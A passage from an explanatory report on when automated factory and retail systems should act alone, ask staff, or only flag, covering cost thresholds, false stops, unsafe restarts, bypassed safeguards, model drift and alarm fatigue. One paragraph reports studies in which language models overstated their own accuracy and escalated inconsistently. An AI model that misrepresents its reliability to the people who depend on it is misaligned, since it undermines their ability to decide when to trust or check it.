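The reviewer's mistakes cost far more than the reviewer's time. Of the $1,170, missed confirmations account for $1,000 and the review for $10. Even if delay does no harm, asking a reviewer who is right less than about 86% of the time costs more than acting without review. Buyers therefore need the reviewer's error rates as well as the model's, and a later section covers the accuracy of factory staff. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed comparing people and automation this way, using the misses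 and false alarms of both.

Horvitz showed that adding the option to ask replaces the single threshold with two. For the press, if delay does no harm, the cheapest choice is to ignore detections with a probability below about 0.5%, ask about those between 0.5% and 26%, and act on those above 26%. If delay costs $10,000 per real event, asking is cheapest only between 0.6% and 11%. Once delay costs more than about $39,700, asking is never the cheapest choice.

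So far, we have assumed that the reviewer always answers. In a confirm-first system, every unanswered request about a real event becomes a miss. If more than about 5% of the requests from the press go unanswered, confirm-first action costs more than stopping automatically. If 30% go unanswered, then excluding delay, confirm-first action costs about $3,820 per detection, while action with veto costs about $1,300 because the press stops when nobody replies. The basic rule therefore also applies when nobody answers, and the system should act if *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*) and do nothing if it is below.

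The downside of asking also grows with the reviewer's workload. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) models this by making the expected loss from referring a case depend on how much the person already has to do. A request worth sending to an idle inspector may not be worth sending to one who already has ten waiting.

### Where the probability comes from

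A mark with a confidence score of 0.80 isn't necessarily a real defect 80% of the time, and the proportion can change when defects become rarer. To estimate *p*, a factory can have people carefully check a sample of detections with similar scores. If 40 of 200 are real, the best estimate is 20%, and the true figure probably lies between 15% and 26%. That whole range is far above the press's 3.8% threshold, so a larger sample would not change the choice between stopping and ignoring.

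Systems built on language models carry an additional risk because buyers may be tempted to let the model decide when to ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons. They also varied widely in how readily they acted. Some were as likely to act as to ask when their accuracy was about 54%, while others still asked more often than they acted when it was above 90%, and neither size nor model family predicted which. Training one model to work out the expected costs step by step largely solved the problem, but only when it was given an accurate figure for its own reliability.

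Pathak and Krishna found similar weaknesses in six models that interpret images and text. Quadrupling the stated penalty for asking a question did not change how often the models asked. In three of the six combinations of model and fault type that they examined, moving "cannot be determined" from last to first in the list of answers reduced how often the models chose it from at least 78% to at most 6%. Pathak and Krishna conclude that measured accuracy and stated penalties should determine when a robot asks, not the model's confidence. Neither study tested factory inspection cameras, but the same solution works for them if engineers set the thresholds outside the model, as Bosch did with its ten rules for injector needles.

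### Why money does not settle an accusation

Suppose a camera system flags a shopper for possibly hiding a $30 item. Missing a theft costs the shop $30. If a false accusation costs it $20 in staff time and lost business, the basic rule sets the threshold for accusing someone at 40%. At that threshold, six in ten accused shoppers could be innocent.

The $20 figure is flawed because it covers only the shop's share of the cost. The shopper bears the humiliation and gets almost none of the benefit. Raising *F* to $3,000 to cover the shopper's distress would lift the threshold to 99%, but no market sets a price for that distress, and the shopper never agreed to one. Whoever picks the number is deciding how many innocent people the shop may accuse. Averages also don't show who those people are. If the model mistakes a tremor or a walking frame for concealment, the same customers may face suspicion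 on every visit.

The shopper may leave within a minute, but a missed theft costs only the price of the goods. A false accusation is hard to undo, even with an apology, if neighbours saw it. An employee can also learn things that the camera can't, such as whether the shopper brought the bottle from home or has already paid at another counter.

The answers favour letting the system alert an employee or ask the shopper to scan an item again. A mistaken request to rescan is easy to put right and accuses nobody. Only a person who has checked the facts should decide whether to accuse someone, because a guard who merely repeats the system's conclusion does not protect the shopper. A camera that applied one standard to everyone might make stops fairer, since employees also accuse innocent people and some are prejudiced. That is a reason to give staff better evidence, but not to let the system make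 accusations.

### The case for automatic action

An automatic system responds in time and applies the same threshold day and night. A system that waits for approval can lose both advantages. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* describes an AI system that works all night and leaves a long queue of recommendations awaiting approval. It also warns that employees who have approved hundreds of sound recommendations may stop examining them. If they do, the approval step delays the response and adds little scrutiny.

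Even an attentive person may not improve the decision. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies an Israeli cheese factory where sensors signal when any of 30 milk containers is empty, and an operator then presses a button to flush the container with detergent. The sensors produce about 144 alerts a day, of which roughly one a month is false. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, while checking an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production. By the basic rule, flushing is the better choice if an alert is more than 87% likely to be true, and these alerts are 99.975% likely to be true.

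The operators estimated that, about 90% of the time, they could tell from memory whether a container was empty. But false alerts are so rare that even when an operator suspects the container is full, it is 99.8% likely to be empty. Going to check would then cost about 748 shekels on average, compared with 11 for pressing the button. The operator should therefore always press it, so, on these figures, the factory would lose nothing if the system started the flush by itself.

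Douer and colleagues also described to staff a case in which an operator trusted a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator they interviewed thought the action was mostly correct, but the shift supervisor, quality manager, finance chief and a production worker all held the operator in the case responsible. They asked only one person in each job, so this is weak evidence about attitudes in general. It illustrates how a confirmation step can give people someone to blame without improving the decision.

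The argument for automation is strongest where serious harm could follow within minutes. *Alarm management*, written by a former inspector, says that safety at major hazard sites must not depend on a person's response to an alarm.

### The case for human decision

The right response can depend on facts the model doesn't receive. According to Manufacturing Today, stopping a machine may be harmless during a planned changeover but disastrous in the middle of a time-sensitive process. In the case Douer and colleagues described, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier but was out of the control room when the alert came. Either the supervisor or software that compared each alert with a record of recent fillings could have prevented the loss, so context is a reason to prefer a person only until engineers can measure it reliably.

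People are harder to replace when something unexpected happens. The estimate of *p* comes from past detections. If a supplier changes a coating and the camera system flags its sheen as a defect, the old estimate no longer applies, and an automatic gate may reject every part for hours. An inspector handling the parts would probably notice the mistake by the third one. Manufacturing Today makes the related point that a single wrong recommendation may do more damage than thousands of correct ones can justify.

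A factory that automates all its ordinary decisions still needs people for the unusual ones, and those people will have had less practice. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator, who typically remains responsible for abnormal conditions.

The third argument is accountability. An employee can explain a decision to a customer, hear an objection, and raise a faulty procedure with management. But this helps little if the employee had neither the time nor the information to decide otherwise, as the milk case shows. A company can also hold a named manager responsible for the thresholds and their results without having anyone approve each action.

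The best reason to keep people involved is the need to recover from the unexpected. This requires someone who watches the rejection rate and can switch the gate off, but it doesn't justify asking people to approve the rejection of every needle. Having a person approve individual actions makes sense when the context changes from case to case, the person can see that context, and the decision can wait.

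### How manufacturers say they draw the line

Most public statements from 2025 and 2026 come from companies that sell factory software and equipment. Many concern AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps, rather than cameras with one task. Bosch both runs factories and sells software to them. In *Factory 2030 runs on more than code*, Jung (2025), the head of Bosch's industrial software business, writes that agents should handle routine interventions and defer to people when their confidence is low. One of the examples is an agent that reshuffles shifts and reassigns workers. The case for automatic action is weaker there than for rescheduling a machine, because workers bear the effects of any errors.

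In BizTech's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026), Russ Ford, an executive at the industrial control systems maker Honeywell, makes a similar distinction. He favours autonomy for repetitive work with plenty of data, defined procedures and well-understood outcomes. He would keep people involved in safety-critical decisions, emergencies, regulatory compliance, changes to operating limits and novel situations. Fixed rules should constrain every action, however the AI arrives at it. For example, the AI might update a logbook automatically but need authorisation to change a critical process.

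Others are more cautious about letting AI act by itself. HighByte, a data software company, offers manual, assisted and autonomous modes for an agent that configures data connections. In IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, which HighByte sponsored, the company's chief technology officer says of the autonomous mode, "I don't think we're totally ready for it." Industry Today's *Who's Liable When Industrial AI Agents Go Wrong?* would require human approval for any agent action that affects operations, safety or data integrity, and would bar generative AI from controlling equipment altogether.

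One reason for this caution is that a language model may give different answers to the same question. An inspection model that always gives the same image the same score does not have that problem, although the score may be wrong every time. A factory can therefore have a strict policy for agents and still let a camera system push needles off a belt.

Manufacturing Today recommends sorting decisions by consequence, reversibility and uncertainty, and its interviewees, all from technology suppliers, broadly agree. Will Dutton of the automation company UiPath says businesses with high volumes and low margins may be comfortable automating more of their routine decisions. Leonor Marques of Critical Manufacturing, a factory software company, expects systems to act alone in familiar situations while people make the critical decisions. None of these suppliers gives the error rate or cost at which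 a decision should move between systems and people.

Practice appears cruder than the stated policies. According to the Institute for Supply Management's *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (2026), most deployments either let the agent run freely or send every action for approval, so a routine reorder of supplies often goes through the same approval as a line stoppage. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that many AI inspection systems only detect defects and leave the response to operators. Harvard Business Review's *The Best Manufacturers Build AI with Workers, Not for Them* (2026) suggests one reason is that executives are still learning what AI will change on the factory floor, so they find it hard to define which decisions will remain human.

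Many manufacturers nevertheless plan to go further. In *製造業がエージェント型AIでオペレーショナルROIを最大化する方法*, the data software company Snowflake describes its survey, which included about 300 decision-makers in manufacturing. A quarter called their approach to agents "cautious exploration", and 51% planned to have agents running in production within 12 months.

### Permissions for typical detections

The table applies the five questions to common cases. A site's costs and response times could change many of the answers, but not those based on safety or harm to a shopper.

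| Detection | What decides it | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Faint mark that needs no response | Nobody would do anything about it | Record only |
| Scratch on a cheap part | Seconds to act; a good part can return to the line | Automatic diversion to a recheck bin |
| Defect in an expensive part | Diversion is reversible but scrapping isn't | Automatic diversion; confirm-first scrapping |
| No defect found in a part whose failure could injure someone | A miss could be catastrophic, and nobody would see it | No release on the model's verdict alone; keep the existing test |
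| Broken tool or jam that does more damage every second | Delay costs more than a needless stop | Automatic stop, if stopping is safe |
| Slower fault that staff can usually check in time | A miss costs much more than a stop, but staff may not answer | Stop with veto |
| Early bearing wear | Days to respond; a technician can inspect the machine | Flag, with a confirm-first repair order |
| Quality drift that calls for a new machine setting | The effect depends on the product and may spread to later parts | Confirm-first action |
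| Person close to a moving machine | Possible injury | Safety interlock; the model may only add a stop request |
| Low stock of routine supplies | Small cost, and the order is easy to cancel | Automatic order within a spending limit |
| Missed scan at a self-checkout | The shopper can correct it in seconds | Automatic prompt to rescan, then a flag |
| Suspected theft | The shopper bears the error, and an employee can check the facts | Flag only; a person decides what to do |
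| Face that resembles one on a list of wanted people | An innocent person may bear the error, and the law may require human checks | Flag to trained staff only |

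## How automatic stopping and automatic clearing go wrong

People notice when a system stops a machine by mistake, because someone has to restart it, but a defective part cleared by mistake continues to the next step. Most of the cases below involve ordinary sensors and controllers rather than learned models. They still apply to AI, because much of the harm comes from the stop, the restart or the missing check, regardless of the software used.

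### False stops

Process engineers call a false stop a spurious trip, which *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) defines as a safety function activating when nothing requires it. The plant loses production, and staff must investigate and restart, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. If false stops are frequent, staff also lose trust in the function and may bypass it. IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for every safety function, but Ye says safety engineers often ignore this requirement because they concentrate on safety functions that fail to act when needed.

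Even a tiny error rate matters in a camera system because the system makes so many decisions. One that checks a press ten times a second makes 864,000 checks a day. If each check had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a false stop, the press would stop for no reason almost once a day on average. A buyer should therefore set the limit in false stops per week rather than as a percentage of images.

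A common remedy is to wait briefly to see whether the problem clears. The refining trade magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a simulation of a refinery's steam plant in which engineers combined a lower trip point with a time delay. The delay gave the ordinary controls time to correct a milder failure before the plant shut down. A delay works only if it is shorter than the time left before harm occurs.

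False stops are hard to count because a correct stop prevents the event that would have proved it correct. If a press stops and nothing has broken, the stop may have been false, or the tool may have been about to break. Staff should inspect the tool after every stop and record what they find. A growing number of stops with no fault found is the main warning sign.

False stops can be rare when the event has a distinctive pattern. In continuous casting, liquid steel runs through a water-cooled copper mould and leaves it as a solid shell around a liquid core. If the shell sticks to the mould and tears, liquid steel can pour out below the mould in what is called a breakout. The system in *An Intelligent Logic-Based Mold Breakout Prediction System Algorithm for the Continuous Casting* (2022) uses fixed rules to monitor rows of temperature sensors in the copper. As a tear moves down the mould,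 one sensor heats up and then cools, while the one below it starts to heat up. When the system detects this pattern, it can slow or stop the caster so that the shell heals.

At the Bokaro steel plant in India, the system detected all 13 breakouts over six months in 2021 and raised three false alarms in about 5,300 batches of steel. Thirteen breakouts are too few to prove that misses are rare, because a system that misses one in five would still catch all 13 about 5% of the time.

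### Sensor faults

Faulty sensors can cause both false stops and misses. At Bokaro, a broken sensor reads 300°C in the upper part of the mould and 0°C in the lower part, so the software ignores readings outside the range of 50 to 250°C. A sensor that gives odd but plausible readings can cause false alarms, and operators are supposed to disable it. The system needs two working sensors in the same column to recognise a tear. Each column has three, so it stays protected with one disabled. If two fail, the column is no longer protected and the plant should replace the mould.

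Camera and lighting faults can also cause false alarms or missed defects. A speck of dust on the lens may look like a scratch on every part, which inspectors will soon notice. A failed lamp may leave the image so dark that the model finds no scratches, and the software records every part as good. Warning signs include a station that suddenly flags everything or nothing, and a mark that appears at the same spot in every image.

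The software should check each image's brightness and sharpness before the model examines it, and staff can run a part with a known defect through the station at the start of each shift. If either check fails, the system should treat the parts as uninspected and send them to a person.

### Stops that create a hazard

Heat, pressure, gravity and chemical reactions continue to act after a machine stops. For instance, steel that stands too long in a caster solidifies. At Bokaro, the automatic slowdown depends on the steel's type and temperature and on the slab's width.

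The Bokaro system's permission to act also changes during a cast. An ordinary breakout alarm does not stop the caster in the first two metres, or for a minute after a sharp change in speed or steel level. Temperatures swing so much while the mould fills that false alarms would trigger too many automatic stops. Breakouts can also happen in this phase, so the designers added a separate rule to detect them. A factory may likewise need different permissions for start-up, normal running and changeovers.

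Chemicals can keep reacting for hours or weeks after equipment stops. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes a case at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Georgia in 2001. Mechanical problems during a start-up led workers to divert an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic into a waste tank, where it kept decomposing and giving off gas. The gas made the plastic foam up and block the vent, so pressure built up. About 12 hours after the attempted start-up, workers began to open the tank, and its cover blew off and killed three of them.

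At a First Chemical plant in Mississippi in 2002, about 1,200 gallons of a chemical remained in a column that had been shut down for five weeks. Steam leaking through closed valves heated the chemical until it exploded, injuring three workers. No AI ordered either shutdown, but both accidents show why a system must not assume that stopped equipment is safe. CSB advises plants to keep monitoring the temperature and pressure of equipment on standby. Keeping a disturbed plant running can also be dangerous, as in the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery, which the next section covers.

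A stop can also endanger people who are in the middle of a task. If a hoist halts with a heavy part half lowered, the worker guiding it is left beside a hanging load. A gripper that needs power to hold its load may drop it when the power goes off. Before allowing an automatic stop, engineers should work out what will happen to the material, the load and anyone nearby over the next minute and the next hour, and test the stop with material in the machine. Rising temperatures or pressures after a stop are a sign that the process has not reached a safe state. If no stop is safe, the system can slow the machine, or finish the current cycle and then hold.

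### Unsafe restarts

Every false stop leads to a restart, and restarts are riskier than steady running. The US Chemical Safety Board cites an industry estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. The figure dates from the 1990s and concerns refineries and chemical plants, so it shouldn't be applied directly to a packing line. Restarting a packing line is also hazardous, though, because people may still be inside the machine looking for the cause of the stop.

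At Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Alabama, welding dust collected on the sensors that detect parts, and employees routinely entered the robot cells to wipe them. OSHRC's *Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a decision by a judge at the US workplace safety commission, describes how a sensor fault stopped a machine in June 2016 and several employees, including two supervisors, went into the cell to find the problem. Ajin's rules required them first to open a gate that disabled the robots and to hang personal locks on it so that nobody could close it, but nobody attached a lock. A robot started moving and crushed a 20-year-old operator, who died the next day.

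In the 15 minutes before the accident, employees entered cells without locks at least five times in front of supervisors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. Frequent sensor faults had probably made going into the cell seem routine. Employees could reach some sensors from the front, through a light curtain that protected them from the robot, but they couldn't reach the sensor that failed that day this way. Moving that sensor, or cleaning it automatically, would have removed a reason to go in.

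An upgrade can make a restart more dangerous. In 2008, a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia restarted a unit after a long shutdown to replace its control system and a pressure vessel. The new vessel exploded and killed two people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the company had restarted the unit without testing and calibrating the equipment or adequately training operators on the new controls. A factory that adds AI to its controls should therefore test how its equipment restarts as well as how it stops.

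Even if the AI can only stop the machine, the person who restarts it has to check first that nobody is inside. Similarly, the caster at Bokaro can slow down automatically, but an operator has to inspect the mould before bringing the speed back up. Time stamps can show whether people are checking inside the machine, because a restart ten seconds after a stop is too soon for anyone to have looked.

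### One stop spreading along a line

A limit on false stops that looks strict for one detector can be far too loose for a whole line. When ten machines stand in a row with no room for parts between them, all ten stop when one does. If each has one false stop every 20 working days, the line stops every other day. Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, makes a similar criticism of false-trip limits in process plants. One failed shutoff valve on a heater may halt the entire plant, while a bleed valve that opens by mistake may not affect production.

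It is better to start from how many false stops the line can tolerate. If it can tolerate one a week and 20 detectors can each stop it, each detector may cause only one false stop every 20 weeks. Engineers can also leave room for parts to queue between machines. If five minutes' worth of parts are waiting between two machines, a three-minute stop at the first doesn't interrupt the second. However, a longer queue also means more possibly defective parts to recheck if an inspection downstream finds a problem. Another option is to divert a suspect part without stopping the line.

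A stop has spread when a machine with nothing wrong with it stands idle because no parts are arriving or there is nowhere to put finished ones. A stoppage log that records only the idle machine won't show which detector caused the stop.

### Staff disabling the system

People often bypass protective devices. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), reports a 2020–2022 survey of 839 people, most of them workplace safety professionals. On average, they estimated that 27.2% of machines ran with a bypassed safeguard, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. In wood and metal companies, the average estimate was 39.6%. These figures are volunteers' estimates rather than inspection results, and individual answers varied widely.

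According to an earlier German report, which DGUV also summarises, bypassing affected at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. The two surveys differ too much to prove that bypassing has declined, although 57.3% of respondents in the newer one believed it had. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to bypassing.

The most common occasion was fault clearance, which 63.3% of respondents named, followed by set-up and repair. These jobs often require someone to watch a machine move with its guard open. *Machine safety* (2012), by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standard-setting, blames machines, including recent models, that offer no safe way to do such work.

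People also appear to bypass safeguards more often when the safeguards get in their way. In DGUV's survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, but only 14.9% said so of less obstructive devices such as light barriers.

Just over half of the respondents could recall a case in which a superior knew about a bypass. Where managers tolerated bypassing, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% where managers did not. Tolerance may not explain the whole difference, because companies that tolerate bypassing may be careless in other ways.

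An AI stop can be easier to disable than a physical guard. Someone can raise the threshold, leave the system in maintenance mode or hang a rag over the camera. A sudden fall in stops that no repair or model update explains is a sign of this, especially if it happens on only one shift.

Reprimands alone won't solve the problem if the system keeps stopping for no reason. Staff need fewer false stops and a safe, slow mode for clearing faults. If they must switch the AI off, the software should record who did it and why, then switch the AI back on after a set time. Turning the AI off must never turn off a safety interlock.

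AI may also help reduce bypassing. When DGUV asked what would prevent it, 72.4% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, a category that includes cameras that can tell people from machinery. Staff have less reason to bypass a camera that lets work continue when nobody is in danger. But a camera that replaces the guard has to meet the safety standards described earlier.

### What a second detector can fix

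Adding a second detector can reduce either misses or false stops, depending on how the system combines the two. Suppose each detector misses 5% of real events and falsely detects an event in 1% of normal cases, and their errors are independent. If the system stops when either detector detects an event, it misses only the events that both miss, which are 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of real events. But either detector can then cause a false stop, so false stops occur in 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of normal cases. If the system stops only when both detect an event, it misses 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of real events, and false stops occur in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of normal cases.

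| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 1% |
| Two detectors, act if either detects | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Two detectors, act only if both detect | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Three detectors, act if at least two detect | 0.73% | 0.03% |

Acting when either detector triggers makes sense if a miss does much more harm than a false stop. Requiring both to trigger makes sense if false stops are very harmful and another safeguard will deal with the misses. A vote among three detectors gives fewer misses and fewer false stops than a single detector, which is one reason process plants often use three sensors.

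All these figures depend on independence. Two models that share a camera also share its dirty lens, its glare and its blind spots, so the second model cannot see what the first one missed. If the correlation between the detectors' misses is *ρ* and each misses a share *m* of events, the chance that both miss the same event is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

With a correlation of 0.5, acting when either detector fires would miss 2.6% of events, ten times the figure in the table. By the same formula, requiring both to fire would give a false alarm rate of about 0.5%, fifty times the figure in the table.

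Even separate physical devices fail together more often than designers tend to assume. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. For fire and gas detectors, it suggested assuming that 15% of dangerous hidden failures share a cause with another failure, up from the 7% in an industry handbook. If 15% of the misses in the example had a shared cause, a system that acts when either detector alarms would miss about 0.9% of events, nearly four times the figure in the table.

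Shared training data can lead two models to make the same mistakes, even if they use different cameras. If neither has seen a certain kind of crack in training, both may ignore it. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several types of image classifier on the same pictures. Models of the same type made strongly correlated errors, while most correlations between different types were weaker. Errors were also substantially correlated among models built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to specific tasks. Two inspection systems from different suppliers could be built on the same foundation model. Li and colleagues used small training sets and did not try to maximise accuracy, so their exact figures may not apply to factory cameras.

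Adding more models doesn't always help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

A second detector works better if it measures something different from the first. A scale can detect a missing screw that is hidden from the camera, and a force sensor can detect a broken tool when coolant blocks the view. To check whether two detectors are independent, a factory can test both on 400 parts with known defects. If each misses 20, they should have about one miss in common if they are independent. Ten shared misses would mean the second detector adds much less protection than the table suggests.

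### Misses read as approval

The system in effect approves any part it doesn't flag, and the record looks the same whether the image clearly showed a sound part or the model missed a crack. Staff learn of the mistake only when a later test or a customer finds the defect.

*Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025), a Siemens study, measured how badly automatic clearing can go wrong. On lines that make circuit boards, automated optical inspection photographs the solder joints and flags those whose measurements fall outside set limits. A person then checks the flagged boards, most of which are good. The study tested models that would automatically clear flags they classified as false before the boards reached that person.

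The experiment measured the slip rate, which is the share of defective items that a model wrongly clears, and the share of false flags that people would no longer have to check. The targets, set in advance, were a slip rate of at most 1% and a reduction in manual work of at least 40%.

The data consisted of measurements of individual solder joints that had been flagged as defective, and about 99% of the flags were false. A dummy model that cleared every joint was 99.2% accurate but would have let every defect through, so accuracy is almost useless as a measure here.

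Pfab and Rothering used the older half of the data for training and testing, and trained each model ten times with different random starting points. Two random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees, met both targets on average, though the results varied a lot between runs. Pfab and Rothering then ran these two models on the newer half, divided into five consecutive periods, to see how they would have performed in the factory.

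| Later period | Balanced random forest: slip rate | Balanced random forest: less manual work | Standard random forest: slip rate | Standard random forest: less manual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 67.5% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 48.7% | 14.6% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 65.3% | 15.0% | 65.4% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 78.0% | 10.9% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 41.5% | 11.0% | 39.7% |

The slip rate was 5 to 15 times the target, and it was already far too high in the first period. Out of 10,000 flagged joints, about 100 would be defective. The target allowed one of them to slip through, but the models would have cleared 5 to 15. The reduction in manual work stayed above its target in every period except the last, when the standard random forest fell just short, so a manager who looked only at the hours saved would have considered the project a success.

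Choosing the threshold after seeing the correct answers can also make a model look better than it is. Another model, XGBoost, could have cleared 92.5% of the false flags within the slip limit with a threshold chosen this way, but it often exceeded the limit when the threshold was fixed beforehand, as it would have to be in a factory. Buyers should ask vendors when they chose the threshold used in their test results.

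### Drift

The Siemens models failed on later data because of drift. When Pfab and Rothering plotted the measurements, they found clusters that appeared only during certain periods. Test engineers on such lines regularly change what the inspection measures and which values are acceptable, so if a model was trained on last month's data, the task may be different this month.

The original test missed the problem because it split the older data at random. This put items from the same period in both the training set and the test set, so the models had been trained on examples much like those in the test. A buyer should insist on a test with data collected after all the training data, preferably from a period that includes a product change or a new batch of material.

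Possible signs of drift include new combinations of measurements, a shift in the model's scores and a change in the share of items it clears. None of these measures the slip rate directly. In the Siemens data, the standard random forest reduced manual work by 65% in the third period and by a similar amount, within two percentage points, in the first, but its slip rate was 15% in one period and about 10% in the other. When a product, supplier, lamp or inspection limit changes, the safest response is to send all flagged items back to people until the model has passed a new test.

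### How automatic clearing hides its own mistakes

Measuring the slip rate requires someone to find out which cleared items were defective. Before the factory installs the model, an inspector examines every flagged board and records whether the defect is real. Engineers use these records as labels to train the model and measure its errors. Once the model clears boards automatically, inspectors see only the boards it doesn't clear, so they can tell when it sends them too many good boards but not when it clears a bad one. Pfab and Rothering point out that this problem is inherent in the business case, since the savings come from no longer producing the labels.

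Retraining can make these errors worse. Suppose a new type of crack appears and the model clears the boards that have it. If the database records every cleared board as good, the next version of the model will learn from examples in which that crack is labelled harmless. If the database leaves cleared boards out, the next version won't be trained on the crack. A later electrical test may catch some of the defects, but a weak joint can pass that test and fail months later, after the product has reached a customer.

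If a system scraps parts automatically and nobody examines them, the factory can't tell how many good parts it is throwing away, and a high rejection rate may look like a production problem. Sending rejects to a recheck bin lets staff record which ones were actually defective. For cleared items, staff need to check a random sample to estimate how many were cleared by mistake, as a later section explains.

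## How many alerts staff can handle

Several safeguards described so far send doubtful cases to a person. Staff may have to go through a recheck bin, examine every flagged board after a model drifts, or inspect a tool after each stop. Each task is reasonable by itself, but the same few people often have to do all of them, and the combined load can cause alert fatigue.

Most of the evidence comes from refineries, chemical plants and pipelines, where each control room operator watches hundreds of measurements. These industries call alerts "alarms" and have counted them for decades.

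### How alert fatigue arises

The simplest limit on how many alerts staff can handle is time. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes a study in which researchers watched videos of operators handling simulated plant upsets and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. Earlier research on mental workload suggested that people should be busy at most 80% of the time. That leaves 480 seconds in every ten minutes, enough for about ten alarms.

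Distrust builds more slowly. If 99 of the last 100 alerts were false, ignoring the next one will usually save time and do no harm, so people learn to ignore them. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, where an explosion killed two workers in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*. They received 300 to 400 a day, or two to three every ten minutes. An operator has time to read that many, so they probably ignored the alarms more because few of them mattered than because there were too many.

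One fault can set off a burst of alerts, which causes trouble even where the average is low. If the lamp over an inspection camera fails and the model starts flagging every part, a line making 100,000 parts a day will send about 69 alerts a minute. Staff could easily miss a message about a jammed press among them.

### What experiments have tested

Researchers have tested the effect of alarm rate more thoroughly than the effect of distrust. Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator* describes experiments at Louisiana State University for an industry consortium. Students responded equally well to one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but alarms began to queue at 20. In hour-long sessions, serious queues formed only at 30.

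Professional operators also fell behind at 30 alarms per ten minutes. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, they took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. At 26 seconds each, they could handle only 23 alarms in ten minutes. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), which concerns pipeline control rooms, recommends a limit of one alarm a minute.

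Experiments on false alarms have given less consistent results. In a 1995 laboratory study by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, about nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, so if half were true, they responded to about half. Someone who does this and can't tell true alarms from false ones will miss about half of the real events. The study didn't test alarms that were true only 1% of the time, but someone who responded to those in the same way would miss nearly all of the real events.

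Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* reports a different result. Participants had to pick out target alarms that made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages, which appeared every one, four or eight seconds. The share of targets did not affect detection, but the speed of the messages did. The two results are compatible because Stanton measured whether people could find the important messages, while Bliss and colleagues measured whether they chose to respond, and factory staff need to do both.

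Other common claims are based on experience. For example, Chemical Engineering's *Understand Cure High Alarm Rates* argues that operators can handle ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple. That is plausible, but an hour-long experiment cannot show how operators cope over a 12-hour shift or after a year of false alarms.

### The benchmarks and what plants achieve

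Three documents set the usual limits. ISA-18.2 is the American standard for alarm systems in process plants, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. EEMUA 191 is a guide that an association of industrial equipment users first published in 1999. Its fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The table is based on IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which combines figures from the three documents.

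| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in steady operation | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Up to 2.5% | More than 2.5% |

One alarm every ten minutes is acceptable, and two is the most an operator can manage over a long period. An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes.

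These numbers rest largely on practitioners' experience. The argument for one alarm per ten minutes is that an operator needs about that long to assess the problem, correct it and see the process recover. Research on the limit of ten alarms after an upset came later, and the 49-second estimate gave that limit some support. Companies in the consortium that Reising and Montgomery studied complained that the EEMUA figures ignore how large, complex or automated a plant is. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that the benchmarks suit large process plants with central control rooms, and that other industries should adjust them.

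Many plants have exceeded these limits. A survey for HSE in the late 1990s found an average of about five alarms per ten minutes. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 consoles, mostly in North America, from about 2001 to 2003. The average was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes and the median was 1.77. About a third of the consoles met the target of one per ten minutes, and 24 of the 37 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms.

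The averages included upsets as well as steady running, so the consoles compared worse with the benchmark than they would have on steady running alone. But companies mostly supplied data from their better consoles, so the typical plant may have done worse. The figures are more than 20 years old, and they don't show whether the rates plants achieved were safe.

### Milford Haven and the decision to keep running

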